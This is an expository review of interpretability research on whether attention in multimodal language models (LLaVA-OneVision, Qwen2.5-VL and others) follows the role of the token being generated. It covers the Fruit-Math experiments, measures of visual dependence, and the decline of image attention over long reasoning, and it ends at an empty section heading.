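# Whether attention in multimodal language models follows the role of the token being generated

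## How a multimodal model attends while it writes

A multimodal language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, attention determines how much the model draws on the image, the prompt and the words it has already written. This balance can change from one token to the next. Researchers have begun to ask whether it changes with the next token's role, and whether the model depends on that change.

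In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B a photograph of a strawberry and an unrelated puzzle about dividing cups of raisins among batches of cookies, a pairing they named Fruit-Math. The model wrote, "The fruit in the image is strawberry. The answer to the math puzzle is ..." The word "strawberry" can come only from the photograph, and "12" only from the puzzle. Words such as "The", "in" and "is" follow from the answer format set in the prompt and depend little on either the photograph or the puzzle. The natural guess is that the model attends to the photograph when it writes "strawberry" and to the puzzle when it writes "12".

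### One sequence for image and text

Models of this kind have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and turns them into vectors. A projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for its own tokens. The decoder, a language model further trained on images, then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. *Gaze Heads*, by Gandikota and Bau, describes each patch as one image token in this sequence. The sequence grows by one position with every token the model writes.

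The two model families that Gupta and colleagues examined order their input differently. LLaVA-OneVision places the image before the puzzle and the instruction, while Qwen2.5-VL places it after them. This matters because decoders use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The prompt can therefore take in information from the image in LLaVA-OneVision but not in Qwen2.5-VL, where the image positions can instead take in information from the prompt.

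### What attention computes

At each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors made from whatever vector the position currently holds. The query of position *i* meets the key of every position *j* that the mask allows, and the results become weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

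*d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which produces positive weights that sum to one. The output *o* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

Suppose there are only three positions: an image token showing part of the strawberry, a token from the puzzle, and the position holding "is", from which the model will produce its next word. Let *d* be 4, let the query at "is" be (2, 0, 2, 0), and let the three keys be (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The query-key products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, whose exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.665 for the image token, 0.090 for the puzzle token and 0.245 for "is" itself. If the values, shortened to two numbers each, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), the output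 is about (7.14, 1.39), most of which comes from the image token.

If the image token's value is changed to (0, 0) and its key stays the same, the weight on the image token is still 0.665, but the token contributes nothing. A position can therefore have a large weight without making a large contribution, and much of the later dispute depends on this distinction.

A real model runs many such calculations side by side. Each one is an attention head, with its own way of making queries, keys and values, and the heads sit in layers, so that each layer works on vectors that the layers below have already mixed. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, by Gandikota and Bau's count. To get one number per step out of all this, Gupta and colleagues add up the weights that a step gives to every token in one part of the input, then average over the *L* layers and the *H* heads in each:

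$$\alpha_t(c) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in c} A_t[l, h, t, j]$$

This is the attention share of part *c* at step *t*. In the toy example, which has a single head, the image's share is 0.665. Shares over all parts of the input sum to one, so the image's share can rise just because another part's share has fallen. Averaging also hides differences between heads, since one head at 0.9 and another at 0.1 give the same share as two heads at 0.5. Some of the total goes to attention sinks, which are positions that draw much attention but carry little relevant content. One example is the marker at the start of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's sequence, which received about 0.3 of the total in the strawberry answer.

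### The word just written and the word to come

To write token *t*, the decoder takes token *t*−1 as its newest input and computes the query at that token's position. When the model writes "strawberry" after "is", for example, the newest input is "is". One step later, "strawberry" is the newest input and the model writes the full stop. In the first layer, the query depends only on the input token and its position. In higher layers, the query is computed from a vector that already includes context and helps predict the next token. Attention at a single step can therefore reflect the word just written, the word about to be written, or both.

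Gupta and colleagues found that attention to the image was high at the step that wrote "strawberry" and again at the next step, which wrote only a full stop. Labelling steps by their output makes the full stop appear to prompt attention to the image, while labelling them by their input makes the word "is" appear to do so. Both labellings are correct, so a spike one token after a fruit's name is little evidence about punctuation. Experiments that interfere with attention at a chosen word must also account for this offset. To intervene as the model wrote the fruit's name, the researchers had to wait until the newest input was "is".

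### Direct and indirect routes from the image

Image information can reach the step that writes "strawberry" directly, through attention weights on the image tokens, or indirectly, through earlier text positions. If an earlier text position has attended to the image in a lower layer, its keys and values in higher layers carry image information, and a later step can use that information even if it gives the image tokens no weight.

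In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) separated the two routes in InternVL2-76B, a large model that places the image before the prompt. They asked it to describe 80 photographs while they blocked attention between chosen positions. Another language model then compared the objects in each altered description with those in the original and computed an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The practical ceiling was around 0.8 because the scoring model was inconsistent about what counts as an object. When the answer could not attend to the image but the prompt still could, the score was 0.4. For a photograph of pigeons around a bagel, the altered description still mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel. The few words of the prompt, "describe the image", had evidently come to hold a rough summary of the picture.

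The opposite cut stopped the prompt from attending to the image but left the answer free to do so. The score fell to zero, and the model replied that it could not describe images. This zero is harder to interpret than the 0.4. The summary may be indispensable, but the cut also puts the prompt's positions into a state unlike anything in training, and a stock refusal is a plausible reaction to that.

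The result cannot carry over unchanged to Qwen2.5-VL, where the mask prevents the prompt from attending to the image. Only the few markers after the image and the earlier words of the answer can pass image information to later tokens. Those earlier words matter somewhat in any model. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports that cutting direct access to the image did more damage before the model had written the relevant attributes into its answer than afterwards. The earlier cut did damage even though text positions that had already drawn on the image stayed in place. Once an attribute is in the text, later steps can read it from there, so a low share of attention on the image late in an answer is weak evidence that the answer no longer depends on the image.

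### Ways of assigning a functional role

A token's functional role is the job it does in the answer. "Strawberry" is a grounding token because choosing it correctly depends on a particular part of the input. "Is" and the full stop are connective tokens, which link parts of the answer, format it or keep it grammatical. The full stop also belongs to the handoff, where the answer moves from one task to the next. One short answer is easy to sort by eye, but sorting thousands requires a rule, and researchers have chosen rules that classify some tokens differently.

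The easiest way to assign a role to a token is by its part of speech. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) used an automatic tagger to divide the tokens in model answers to mathematical problems with diagrams into content tokens (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals) and all others. This rule works on any text, but it doesn't take the task into account.

Gupta and colleagues instead prescribed the format of the answer and used another model, Gemini, to tag each token by its place in that format: the lead-in to the fruit, the fruit's name, the handoff, the lead-in to the number, or the number. These tags fit the task closely, but they exist only where there is a template. They can also be coarse. Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes "peaches" as two tokens, "pe" and "aches", and both are tagged as the fruit's name, even though the text alone is probably almost enough to predict "aches" after "pe".

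One can also ignore the kind of word and measure its need for the image. *PEAR* (2026) compares the probability of each written token with and without the image *I*, holding the question *q* and the earlier words fixed:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi(o_t \mid I, q, o_{<t})}$$

If "strawberry" had a probability of 0.90 with the photograph and 0.05 without it, the ratio would be about 0.06. For "is", at 0.99 either way, it would be 1. The more a token's probability changes when the image is removed, the greater its visual dependence. The probability can also rise. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026), which obscures the image with noise instead of removing it, identifies tokens that become more likely as the image becomes less clear. Because the earlier words stay fixed, the measure captures only what the image adds to the text so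 far, so a second mention of the strawberry would show little visual dependence.

*Looking to Learn* (Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) gives "red" as an example of a word for which people rely on vision and "therefore" as one for which they rely on knowledge of language. The rules for classifying tokens mostly agree on these two words. "Red" is an adjective wherever it appears, but if an answer has already described the car as red, the second "red" can be predicted almost without the image. "Therefore" is a connective by its meaning, and in a template for worked solutions it might mark the move from the working to the result. Removing the image should barely change its probability, unless the image determines the choice between "therefore" and "however".

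The article "a" or "an" is the hard case, because grammar and the template place it in the lead-in, yet it may well depend heavily on the image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote in the Fruit-Math task that the fruit was "an apple", the choice of "an" over "a" already depended on which fruit it was. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in captions from six models, which were already drawing on the horse in the image when they wrote the "a" of "a horse". For each function word that introduced an object, the study mapped the image regions bearing on that word and then blanked out the top-ranked ones. This made both the function word and the noun to come less likely, and it lowered the noun's probability more than blanking out the regions for the caption's other function words did.

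Their function words include numerals, such as the "three" in "three children", but *Not All Tokens See Equally* counts numerals as content words. So even sorting words by part of speech does not give one fixed division between function and content words.

Ganescu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained a small model with a gate that sets, for each token, how much the prediction relies on text alone and how much on a representation that includes the image. The model relied more on the image for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and more on text for conjunctions, punctuation and auxiliary verbs. It used the image more for determiners, numerals and prepositions than for other function words. However, the model received each image as a single vector, and a version without the gate did about as well on questions about images (50.6 against 50.0), so the gate's settings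 show which source the model tended to use for each kind of word, not which it needed.

A token's part of speech can be a poor guide to how much it needs the image. In answers to geometry problems, *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) found that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens carried 74.1% of the total visual dependence. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals make up a far larger share of any such text, so most of these content tokens must have scored low. Still, a study of whether need varies with role cannot use measured need to label the roles, because the answer would be yes by construction. Labels based on part of speech or templates avoid this circularity, but they misclassify words like "an".

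### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model attends to what it is writing about runs together three claims.

One claim is that the attention share varies with the token's role. Testing it requires attention weights from every step, role labels assigned without consulting those weights, and a way to separate role from position in the answer. In the strawberry answer, the fruit comes early and the number late, so a share that merely drifted as the answer grew could be mistaken for an effect of role. Asking for the same two tasks in the opposite order distinguishes the effect of role from that of position.

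A different claim is that the model attends to the part of the image showing the thing it is naming. The image's share of attention could stay at 0.2 through a whole caption while attention moved from the cat to the sink, or it could rise at the word "cat" while attention landed on the wallpaper. Testing this claim therefore requires measuring where in the image attention falls. Kaduri and colleagues used automatic segmentation to outline 231 objects in 68 images and found that, in the middle layers, attention peaked on the named object or within one image token of it in about 73% of cases. Gandikota and Bau used six-panel comic strips, whose panels have clear borders and a set order.

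The strongest claim is that the output depends on that attention, and recording attention cannot establish this. Gandikota and Bau say that, in the attention heads they study, the link between attention and the description is a correlation, and that the causal test is to redirect the attention and see whether the description follows. If the same interference at other tokens or in other heads has as much effect, the damage may be general disruption. Removing the image is a different test, because it measures reliance on the image by any route.

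Wahba and colleagues show that a head's attention to the image can be a poor guide to its effect on the word being generated. They picked sets of heads by several criteria, blocked each set's attention to the image, and measured how much the log-probability of the object's name fell. Blocking the heads that attended most to the image, or most to the named object, produced at most 37% of the fall from blocking the same number of heads picked for their estimated effect on the word.

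## Attention shares measured by token role

In *Knowing When to Look*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) noted that most captioning networks of the time attended to the photograph at every word, even one like "of". They added a gate that set, for each word, how much the network drew on the photograph and how much on its memory of the caption so far. The gate gave a direct measure of this balance years before anyone measured it in a decoder.

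### The visual sentinel

The network divided a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of regions and wrote the caption with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from each word to the next. For word *t* it computed two vectors. The vector *c* was a weighted sum of the 49 regions. The vector *s* came from the LSTM's memory, and Lu and colleagues called it the visual sentinel. A gate β mixed them:

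$$\hat{c}_t = \beta_t\, s_t + (1-\beta_t)\, c_t$$

β was the sentinel's weight in a softmax over the sentinel and the image regions. If the exponentiated scores of the 49 regions add up to 9 and the sentinel's is 1, then β is 0.1 and the regions make up 0.9 of the mixture. Lu and colleagues called 1 − β the word's visual grounding probability, which is the image's attention share in a network with one attention head.

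Training used captions alone, with no labels for visual words and no grammatical information. Even so, in sample captions the grounding probability exceeded 0.9 for words such as "red", "woman" and "snowboard" and was low for "of". The average probability across all captions containing a given word was high for objects ("cat"), attributes ("yellow") and numbers ("three"), intermediate for "crossing" and "during", and low for "the" and "to".

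Some words broke the pattern. "Phone" names a visible object, but its grounding probability was fairly low because "cell" often comes just before it. "A" usually scored high at the start of a caption, where no earlier word indicates whether one thing or several will follow, and much lower in "on a table". In both cases the gate followed how well the text alone predicted the word rather than what kind of word it was. A word's grounding probability also varied between collections of photographs. When Lu and colleagues ranked the words that two collections shared, the rank correlation was only 0.483. "Sheep" and "railing" were strongly grounded in one collection but not in the other.

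The network could still use information from the photograph when the grounding probability was low. Lu and colleagues fed a summary vector of the whole image into the LSTM with every word, so the memory behind the sentinel already held visual information. The LSTM's state also entered the final prediction without passing through the gate. A low value therefore indicates that predicting the word required no further information from particular regions.

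### Measuring the share in current decoders

Current decoders have no such gate. Every head in every layer divides its attention among the image, the prompt and the earlier words, and researchers have to add up the weights to find each one's share. Gupta and colleagues did this for four models: LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion.

The Fruit-Math set contains 938 photographs of 11 kinds of fruit, each paired at random with a school mathematics puzzle. The second task, from the ChartQA benchmark, consists of two questions about a chart, so both answers depend on the image. The third presents a photograph with a caption that gets a spatial relation wrong. For instance, the caption may describe a zebra as facing away from the camera when it is facing towards it. The model has to state the relation in the photograph first, then the one in the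 caption.

All three tasks prescribe the wording of the answer, but the models often departed from it. For example, the smallest model wrote "The fruit is pineapple" where the template had "The fruit in the image is". Assigning roles by word position would therefore have mislabeled tokens, so the researchers used Gemini's tags. Gemini received only the tokens of the answer, so the attention weights could not influence the tags.

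Attention sinks such as the start marker make raw shares awkward to compare. Gupta and colleagues therefore subtract from each share its mean over all steps of all answers in the dataset:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t(c) = \alpha_t(c) - \bar{\alpha}(c)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the whole dataset consists of five steps:

| Token written | The | is | strawberry | . | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
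| Image, raw share | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Image, normalised | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Start marker, raw share | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Start marker, normalised | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The image's mean share is 0.11 and the marker's is 0.30. After these means are subtracted, the marker stays close to zero because its share hardly moves, while the image has a clear peak at "strawberry". The image's values at "strawberry" and "is" differ by 0.09 both before and after, so the subtraction does not create or remove any contrast between roles. However, it removes the absolute size of each share. At "12", the image's value of −0.05 corresponds to 6% of the attention, and the marker's value of 0.00 corresponds to five times as much. Because the raw shares sum to one, the normalised values of all parts sum to zero at every step.

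### Shares at the fruit, the number and the handoff

In Fruit-Math, the image's share of attention was low to moderate while the models wrote the lead-in to the fruit, peaked at the fruit's name, and had fallen by the time they wrote the number. The puzzle's share peaked at the number and was low elsewhere. The table gives the differences Gupta and colleagues report. Each is the mean share at the first role minus the mean share at the second. A dash marks a comparison with no reported value.

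| Roles compared | Share of | LLaVA-OV 0.5B | LLaVA-OV 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit's name, its lead-in | Image | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Number, its lead-in | Puzzle | 0.009 | 0.130 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| Handoff, fruit's name | Instruction | – | 0.044 | – | 0.012 |
| First chart answer, its lead-in | Image | – | 0.106 | – | 0.085 |
| First chart answer, its lead-in | Questions | – | 0.019 | – | 0.003 |

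Every difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, even the 0.003 in the last row, so significance does not show that a difference is large. Comparing the differences with the attention shares themselves is a better way to judge their size. In the spatial task, the part of the input the researchers later boosted held a share of only about 0.07 to 0.08 in the two 7B models, so a rise of 0.03 to 0.06 is substantial.

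The smallest model's share of attention on the puzzle barely rose when it generated the number. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its weakness at arithmetic, as it solved about 4% of the puzzles. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 3.8% and 3.7%, and their shares rose by 0.130 and 0.095. These two models attended more to the puzzle when generating the number but nearly always got it wrong, so attending to the relevant source is evidently not enough to use it well. The template asks for the number with no working before it, which probably explains much of the failure.

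The instruction's share peaked twice, at the first word of the answer and at or just after the handoff. Gupta and colleagues interpret the second peak as the model returning to the instruction to determine what to generate next. The figures in the table probably overstate this peak because they compare the handoff with the fruit's name. The image's share is largest at the fruit's name, which leaves less attention for the other parts, so some of the instruction's rise at the handoff may be a recovery from that dip.

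Attention to the model's own earlier words grew steadily through the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses its earlier output to keep to grammar and format. Some growth is inevitable, though, because the answer gets longer. If every earlier word received a constant 0.01, their combined share would climb from 0.01 after one word to 0.15 after fifteen. Any share the earlier words gain must come from the other parts. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in longer reasoning answers, the image's share peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then declines.

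In the chart task, the image's share peaked at the first answer, fell, and peaked again at the second, so it does not always decline over a short answer. The task also separates the effect of a word's source from the effect of its type. Chart answers are often numbers, and writing them raised the image's share, but in Fruit-Math, writing a number raised the share of the puzzle's text.

In the spatial task, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which attended to the photograph when stating the photograph's relation and to the caption when stating the caption's. It failed for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which attended mainly to the caption in both places. LLaVA got both relations right in 21.3% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Qwen. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to the misplaced attention, and they later tested this explanation by boosting attention at the words stating the relations. The measurements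 alone can't establish it, since the two models also differ in training and input order.

### Captions without a template

Dictated answers are unusual text, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that free-form answers remain to be explored. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 500 photographs with the prompt "Describe this image." and divided the words of its captions into object names and other words. When the model generated the other words, hardly any attention went to the image beyond the first two of its 32 layers. When it generated object names, the image's share of attention rose in layers 20 to 27 and exceeded the text's share. The contrast between roles is therefore not a product of the template.

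Wang and colleagues then separated the objects in the photograph from those the model had invented. The model attended to the image about equally for both in layers 20 to 27. To find out whether the attended patches had prompted the invented words, they masked those patches and had the model write the caption again. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. The rest stayed, and attention moved to other patches. A typical case was a "microwave" in a description of a kitchen that had none. Wang and colleagues describe attention in such cases as a routine in which the model attends to some part of the image before it names an object, while the context determines which object it names.

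If this is right, attention does follow the token's role, and more strongly than it would if the model were simply looking things up in the image, because the link holds even when there is nothing there to find. It would also mean that a high share of attention on the image when the model generates an object's name is not evidence that the name came from the image.

### Reversing the order of the tasks

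Gupta and colleagues separated a token's role from its position in the answer by keeping the same input and asking for the number first. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, this reversed the pattern, so the puzzle's share of attention peaked early, at the number, and the image's share peaked late, at the fruit. If attention had drifted with position, the image's share would still have peaked near the start. Input order can't explain the result either, since the image still came before the puzzle.

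Reversing the order also moved the peak that lasts one step past the fruit's name. At the end-of-answer token, the puzzle's share is still high in the standard order, where that token follows the number, while the image's share is still high in the reversed order, where it follows the fruit. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the newest input, because a query made from "strawberry" matches the image tokens well.

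The newest input seems unlikely to account for the main peak as well. In the standard answer, "is" is the newest input twice, once before the fruit and once as the model turns to the number. The image's share is high the first time and has fallen by the second. The difference must come largely from the context that higher layers add to the query, which fits the layer-by-layer results, where the early layers had the flattest profile. The lingering peak does affect the average over handoff tokens, because that average includes the full stop, whose share for the image is partly left over from the fruit.

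Gupta and colleagues also ran a version without images, using Qwen2-7B, the text-only language model on which LLaVA-OneVision-7B is based. They gave it a mathematics puzzle and a short news-style passage about an unnamed sport, such as one in which LeBron James sank a last-second layup. The model had to solve the puzzle and name the sport. Its attention to the passage peaked when it generated the sport's name, and its attention to the puzzle peaked when it generated the number. Attention to the instruction rose at the handoff, as it had with images. Multimodal models may well inherit this pattern from the language models they are built on. If so, it would be a general way of using whichever part of the context is relevant to the next word, including the image.

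### Role and predictability

Reversing the order of the tasks doesn't rule out the possibility that attention to the image rises wherever the text doesn't settle the next word, whatever that word's role. The instruction spells out the template, so a model that has written "The fruit in the" can predict the next word from the text almost with certainty. The fruit's name is the first word that the text leaves open. Comparing the name with its lead-in therefore also compares a hard prediction with several easy ones, and reversing the tasks moves the easy words along with the hard ones.

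Role and predictability go together in other settings as well. A standard measure of how open a prediction is, the entropy of the next-token distribution, is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) measured token entropy in a model that can zoom in on an image by writing the coordinates of a box. Mean entropy was 0.522 for the coordinates, 0.229 for ordinary reasoning and 0.006 for the final answer. The answer is easy to predict here because the written reasoning has nearly settled it, whereas a Fruit-Math number is generated with no working before it. How predictable a role is can therefore depend on the format.

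Attention may also follow token role because models predict some kinds of words in earlier layers than others. In text-only models, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that function words and punctuation become the leading candidate in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. At layer 10, the leading candidate matched the final output almost twice as often when that output was a function word or punctuation. If "in" is already the leading candidate in the early layers, the later layers have little need for information from the image, and Gupta and colleagues found the sharpest peaks mainly in those later layers.

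Predictability alone can't explain which source the model attends to. The number is at least as hard to predict from the preceding text as the fruit, judging by how seldom the models got it right. If the model simply attended more to the image whenever the next word was uncertain, the image's share would rise at both. It rose at the fruit but fell at the number, where the puzzle's share rose instead. So the model's attention depends on what the next word is about. The explanation for the contrast with the lead-in, which the table measures, remains uncertain, because the whole difference of 0.030 to 0.063 could come from the lead-in being easy to predict.

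Evidence from outside Fruit-Math is mixed. In the captions of Lu and colleagues, the "phone" after "cell" has the role of an object name but is easy to predict, and its low grounding favours predictability as the explanation. The invented "microwave" in the captions of Wang and colleagues favours role, because the model still attended to the image even though the kitchen setting made the word likely. However, the two systems differ, since Lu and colleagues trained a gate to choose between relying on the image and relying on the preceding words, and a decoder has no comparable component. Wang and colleagues also did not report how predictable their invented words were.

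*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compared the entropy of the next-token distribution with the entropy of attention, meaning how widely a token's attention is spread, over 97,995 tokens. The correlation was −0.19, so predictability accounts for less than 4% of the variance in attention spread. The image's share of attention could still track predictability closely, because equally narrow attention can fall entirely on the image or entirely on the prompt.

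A fairer test would vary predictability while keeping the role fixed. If the prompt already mentioned that the photograph shows a strawberry, "strawberry" would still be the fruit's name, but the text would nearly determine it. Role would be the better explanation if the image's share of attention stayed high, and predictability would be if the share fell to the level of the lead-in. The "an" in "an apple" allows the opposite test, because it counts as lead-in but already depends on the object named next, as Wahba and colleagues found for such words in captions. If including it has any effect, it should raise the lead-in's average image share and so make the reported difference too small.

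### What the average over heads hides

Each share in the table is an average over every head in every layer. To check the averaging across layers, Gupta and colleagues split the layers of both 7B models into early, middle and late groups. The shares peaked most sharply in the late layers, and sometimes in the middle ones, and were much flatter in the early ones. All three groups gave the image more than its usual share at the fruit's name. The researchers conclude that the average does not hide opposite patterns in different layers.

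However, three groups are a coarse division of the layers. In Wang and colleagues' captions, the image's share rose in layers 20 to 27 and fell again in layers 28 to 32. Splitting the 32 layers into thirds would put most of the rise and all of the fall into the last group. Any grouping by layer also averages over the heads within those layers.

Attention heads can do different things at the same step. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) examined models as they described simple objects in turn. At the token just before an object's colour and shape, some heads attended mainly to that object's image patches and took its features from them. Others attended mainly to the text describing the previous object, which the model needs to move on to the next one without repeating itself. An average over both groups would show moderate attention to each source and hide this division of work. Counting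 the second group's attention as reliance on language instead of vision would also be wrong, because those heads help select the object that the first group attends to.

A small average difference can also hide a large change in a few heads. Wahba and colleagues' method explained the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5 caption by keeping the 71 of the model's 1,024 heads with the highest estimated effect on the word. If those 71 heads raised their attention to the image by 0.5 and the others didn't change, the average would rise by 0.035. The difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about that size, but it could equally come from all heads shifting slightly. The average share can't distinguish these two cases, which would need different explanations. Giving every head equal weight is also hard to justify. When Wahba and colleagues blocked the image from the selected heads, the log-probability of the object's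 name fell by 0.21 to 1.75. Blocking it from random sets of the same number of heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) gives each attention head a different weight. For each head, it measures how strongly the generated word's score responds to small changes in attention, then subtracts the largest response for any text token from the largest for any image token. Heads with a negative result get zero weight. A similar subtraction, using the largest responses across all heads and layers, gives each word a weight, so that "floral" counts for more than "is" in a description of a dress. On questions with labels showing which answer words came from the image and which were filler, the head and word weights together raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.16 to 96.12. The word weight serves much the same purpose as Lu and colleagues'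 grounding probability, but it is based on sensitivity to attention rather than the amount of attention.

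## Whether role still matters in long reasoning

The strawberry answer is 15 words long, but a model that reasons step by step before answering may write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the image's share of attention falls as it writes. If the model describes the image first and calculates later, tokens that name objects could have a high image share simply because they come early, rather than because of their role.

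### The decline in attention to the image

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis recorded attention in eight models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL-3.5, and Molmo2-8B. The models answered questions from the benchmarks WeMath (mathematical problems with diagrams), LogicVista (visual logic puzzles), MMStar (a mixture of perception and reasoning), and HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions about misleading images).

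At each position in the output, the researchers averaged the image's share of attention over all heads, layers and answers. The average peaked early and then declined steadily, as mentioned earlier. The share of the model's own earlier output rose sharply during the first few tens of tokens and kept rising until it dominated. An average could hide a few heads that keep attending to the image, so the researchers also took the highest image share of any head at each step, which declined too. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise and decay on four benchmarks.

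*Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens stays fixed. Part of the decline therefore occurs because those tokens make up a smaller share of the context as the answer grows. Another part may come from the averaging, because later positions include only the longer answers, and questions that need long answers may draw less attention to the image from the start.

### Removing the image midway

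Sammani and Deligiannis then tested whether the models still needed the image. At a chosen step, they deleted the image tokens' stored keys and values from every layer, so later tokens could no longer attend to the image directly. The table gives the accuracy for four of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Removed at step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
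|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, MMStar | 66.9 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, HallusionBench | 74.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 74.6 |

Early removal did the most damage, and by step 200 removal did little harm to most models. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026), an earlier study with a similar design, also found almost no effect after about 200 steps.

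The late removals are a weaker test than these scores suggest, because many answers had ended before the image was removed. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote 109 tokens on average for a HallusionBench question, so removing the image at step 200 or 300 changed nothing for nearly all of its answers. On LogicVista, far more of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers were unfinished at step 300, and accuracy fell by 4 points. If 40% were unfinished, accuracy on those answers would have fallen by 10 points. Qwen3-VL-2B also had many unfinished LogicVista answers at that step but lost only 0.2 points, although its starting score was 33.7, so it had less room to fall.

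Even when the removal is harmless, later tokens may still use visual information that reaches them through the earlier text. Sammani and colleagues checked how much of this information the written reasoning contained by giving another language model the question and the reasoning without the image. On most benchmarks, its accuracy closely followed that of the model that had seen the image.

The effect of removing the image also depended on the layer. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed it from the last five of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers for the whole answer, the model's WeMath score was 73.1, slightly above normal. Removing it from the last ten layers gave 70.5, and from the last fifteen, 52.1. Gupta and colleagues found their sharpest role peaks mainly in the last third of the layers, which would be the last twelve in this model. If the two sets of models behave alike, some of those peaks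 may therefore matter little for accuracy.

### Attention to the relevant part of the image

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, compared the start and end of the same answers, which avoids the problem of short answers dropping out. They also measured attention to the relevant parts of the image. Two annotators drew boxes around every region needed to answer 900 questions, 300 each from HallusionBench, the mathematical benchmark MathVista and the expert-level science benchmark MMMU_Pro. The researchers summed the attention on image tokens inside the boxes and averaged it over the heads of six layers, chosen on separate data because their attention best distinguished relevant regions from the rest of the image.

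They measured this at seven points: the first reasoning token, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the reasoning, the last reasoning token, and the first and last answer tokens. From the first point to the last, attention to the relevant regions fell by 57% to 91%, depending on the model and benchmark. Raghu and Pandev call this evidence collapse. The table compares this drop with the drop in attention to the whole image.

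| Fall in attention, whole image / relevant regions | MathVista | HallusionBench | MMMU_Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | 82.5% / 82.0% | 64.6% / 56.8% | 85.4% / 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 86.8% / 85.7% | 78.0% / 77.8% | 90.9% / 89.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 67.5% / 68.7% | 88.2% / 90.8% | 82.4% / 78.8% |

Attention to the relevant regions fell about as much as attention to the whole image, and in seven of the nine cases it fell slightly less. In both Qwen models, the remaining attention was on average more concentrated on the relevant regions than at the start. These figures don't support Raghu and Pandev's description of the loss of attention as specific to the evidence.

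The choice of layers also limits the result. For the Qwen models, only the first six layers were measured, whereas Sammani and Deligiannis found the strongest attention to the image in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL. And seven measurements in a long answer will miss most words that name an object, so they could easily miss a brief rise in attention to the image.

Low attention to the image was associated with errors on some tasks but not others. On HallusionBench, all three models attended to the image less throughout the answers they got wrong. On MathVista, attention to the image started higher in wrong answers than in correct ones but did not stay higher as the reasoning continued. The pattern on MMMU_Pro was weaker, particularly for the Qwen models.

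Raghu and Pandev also looked at answers where the model was confident (low entropy) but paid little attention to the image. On MMMU_Pro, these were wrong 15 to 40 percentage points more often than confident answers with higher attention. On MathVista, none of them were wrong. The groups contained only two to eight answers each, but in a regression on all the answers, they found the same pattern on MMMU_Pro for two of the three models and no significant effect on MathVista. They suggest that a mathematical problem often lets the model read off the values early and then work with symbols, while other tasks require it to keep consulting the image. If so, the effect of low attention on accuracy depends on what the remaining tokens have to do, which is roughly their role.

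### Returns to the image

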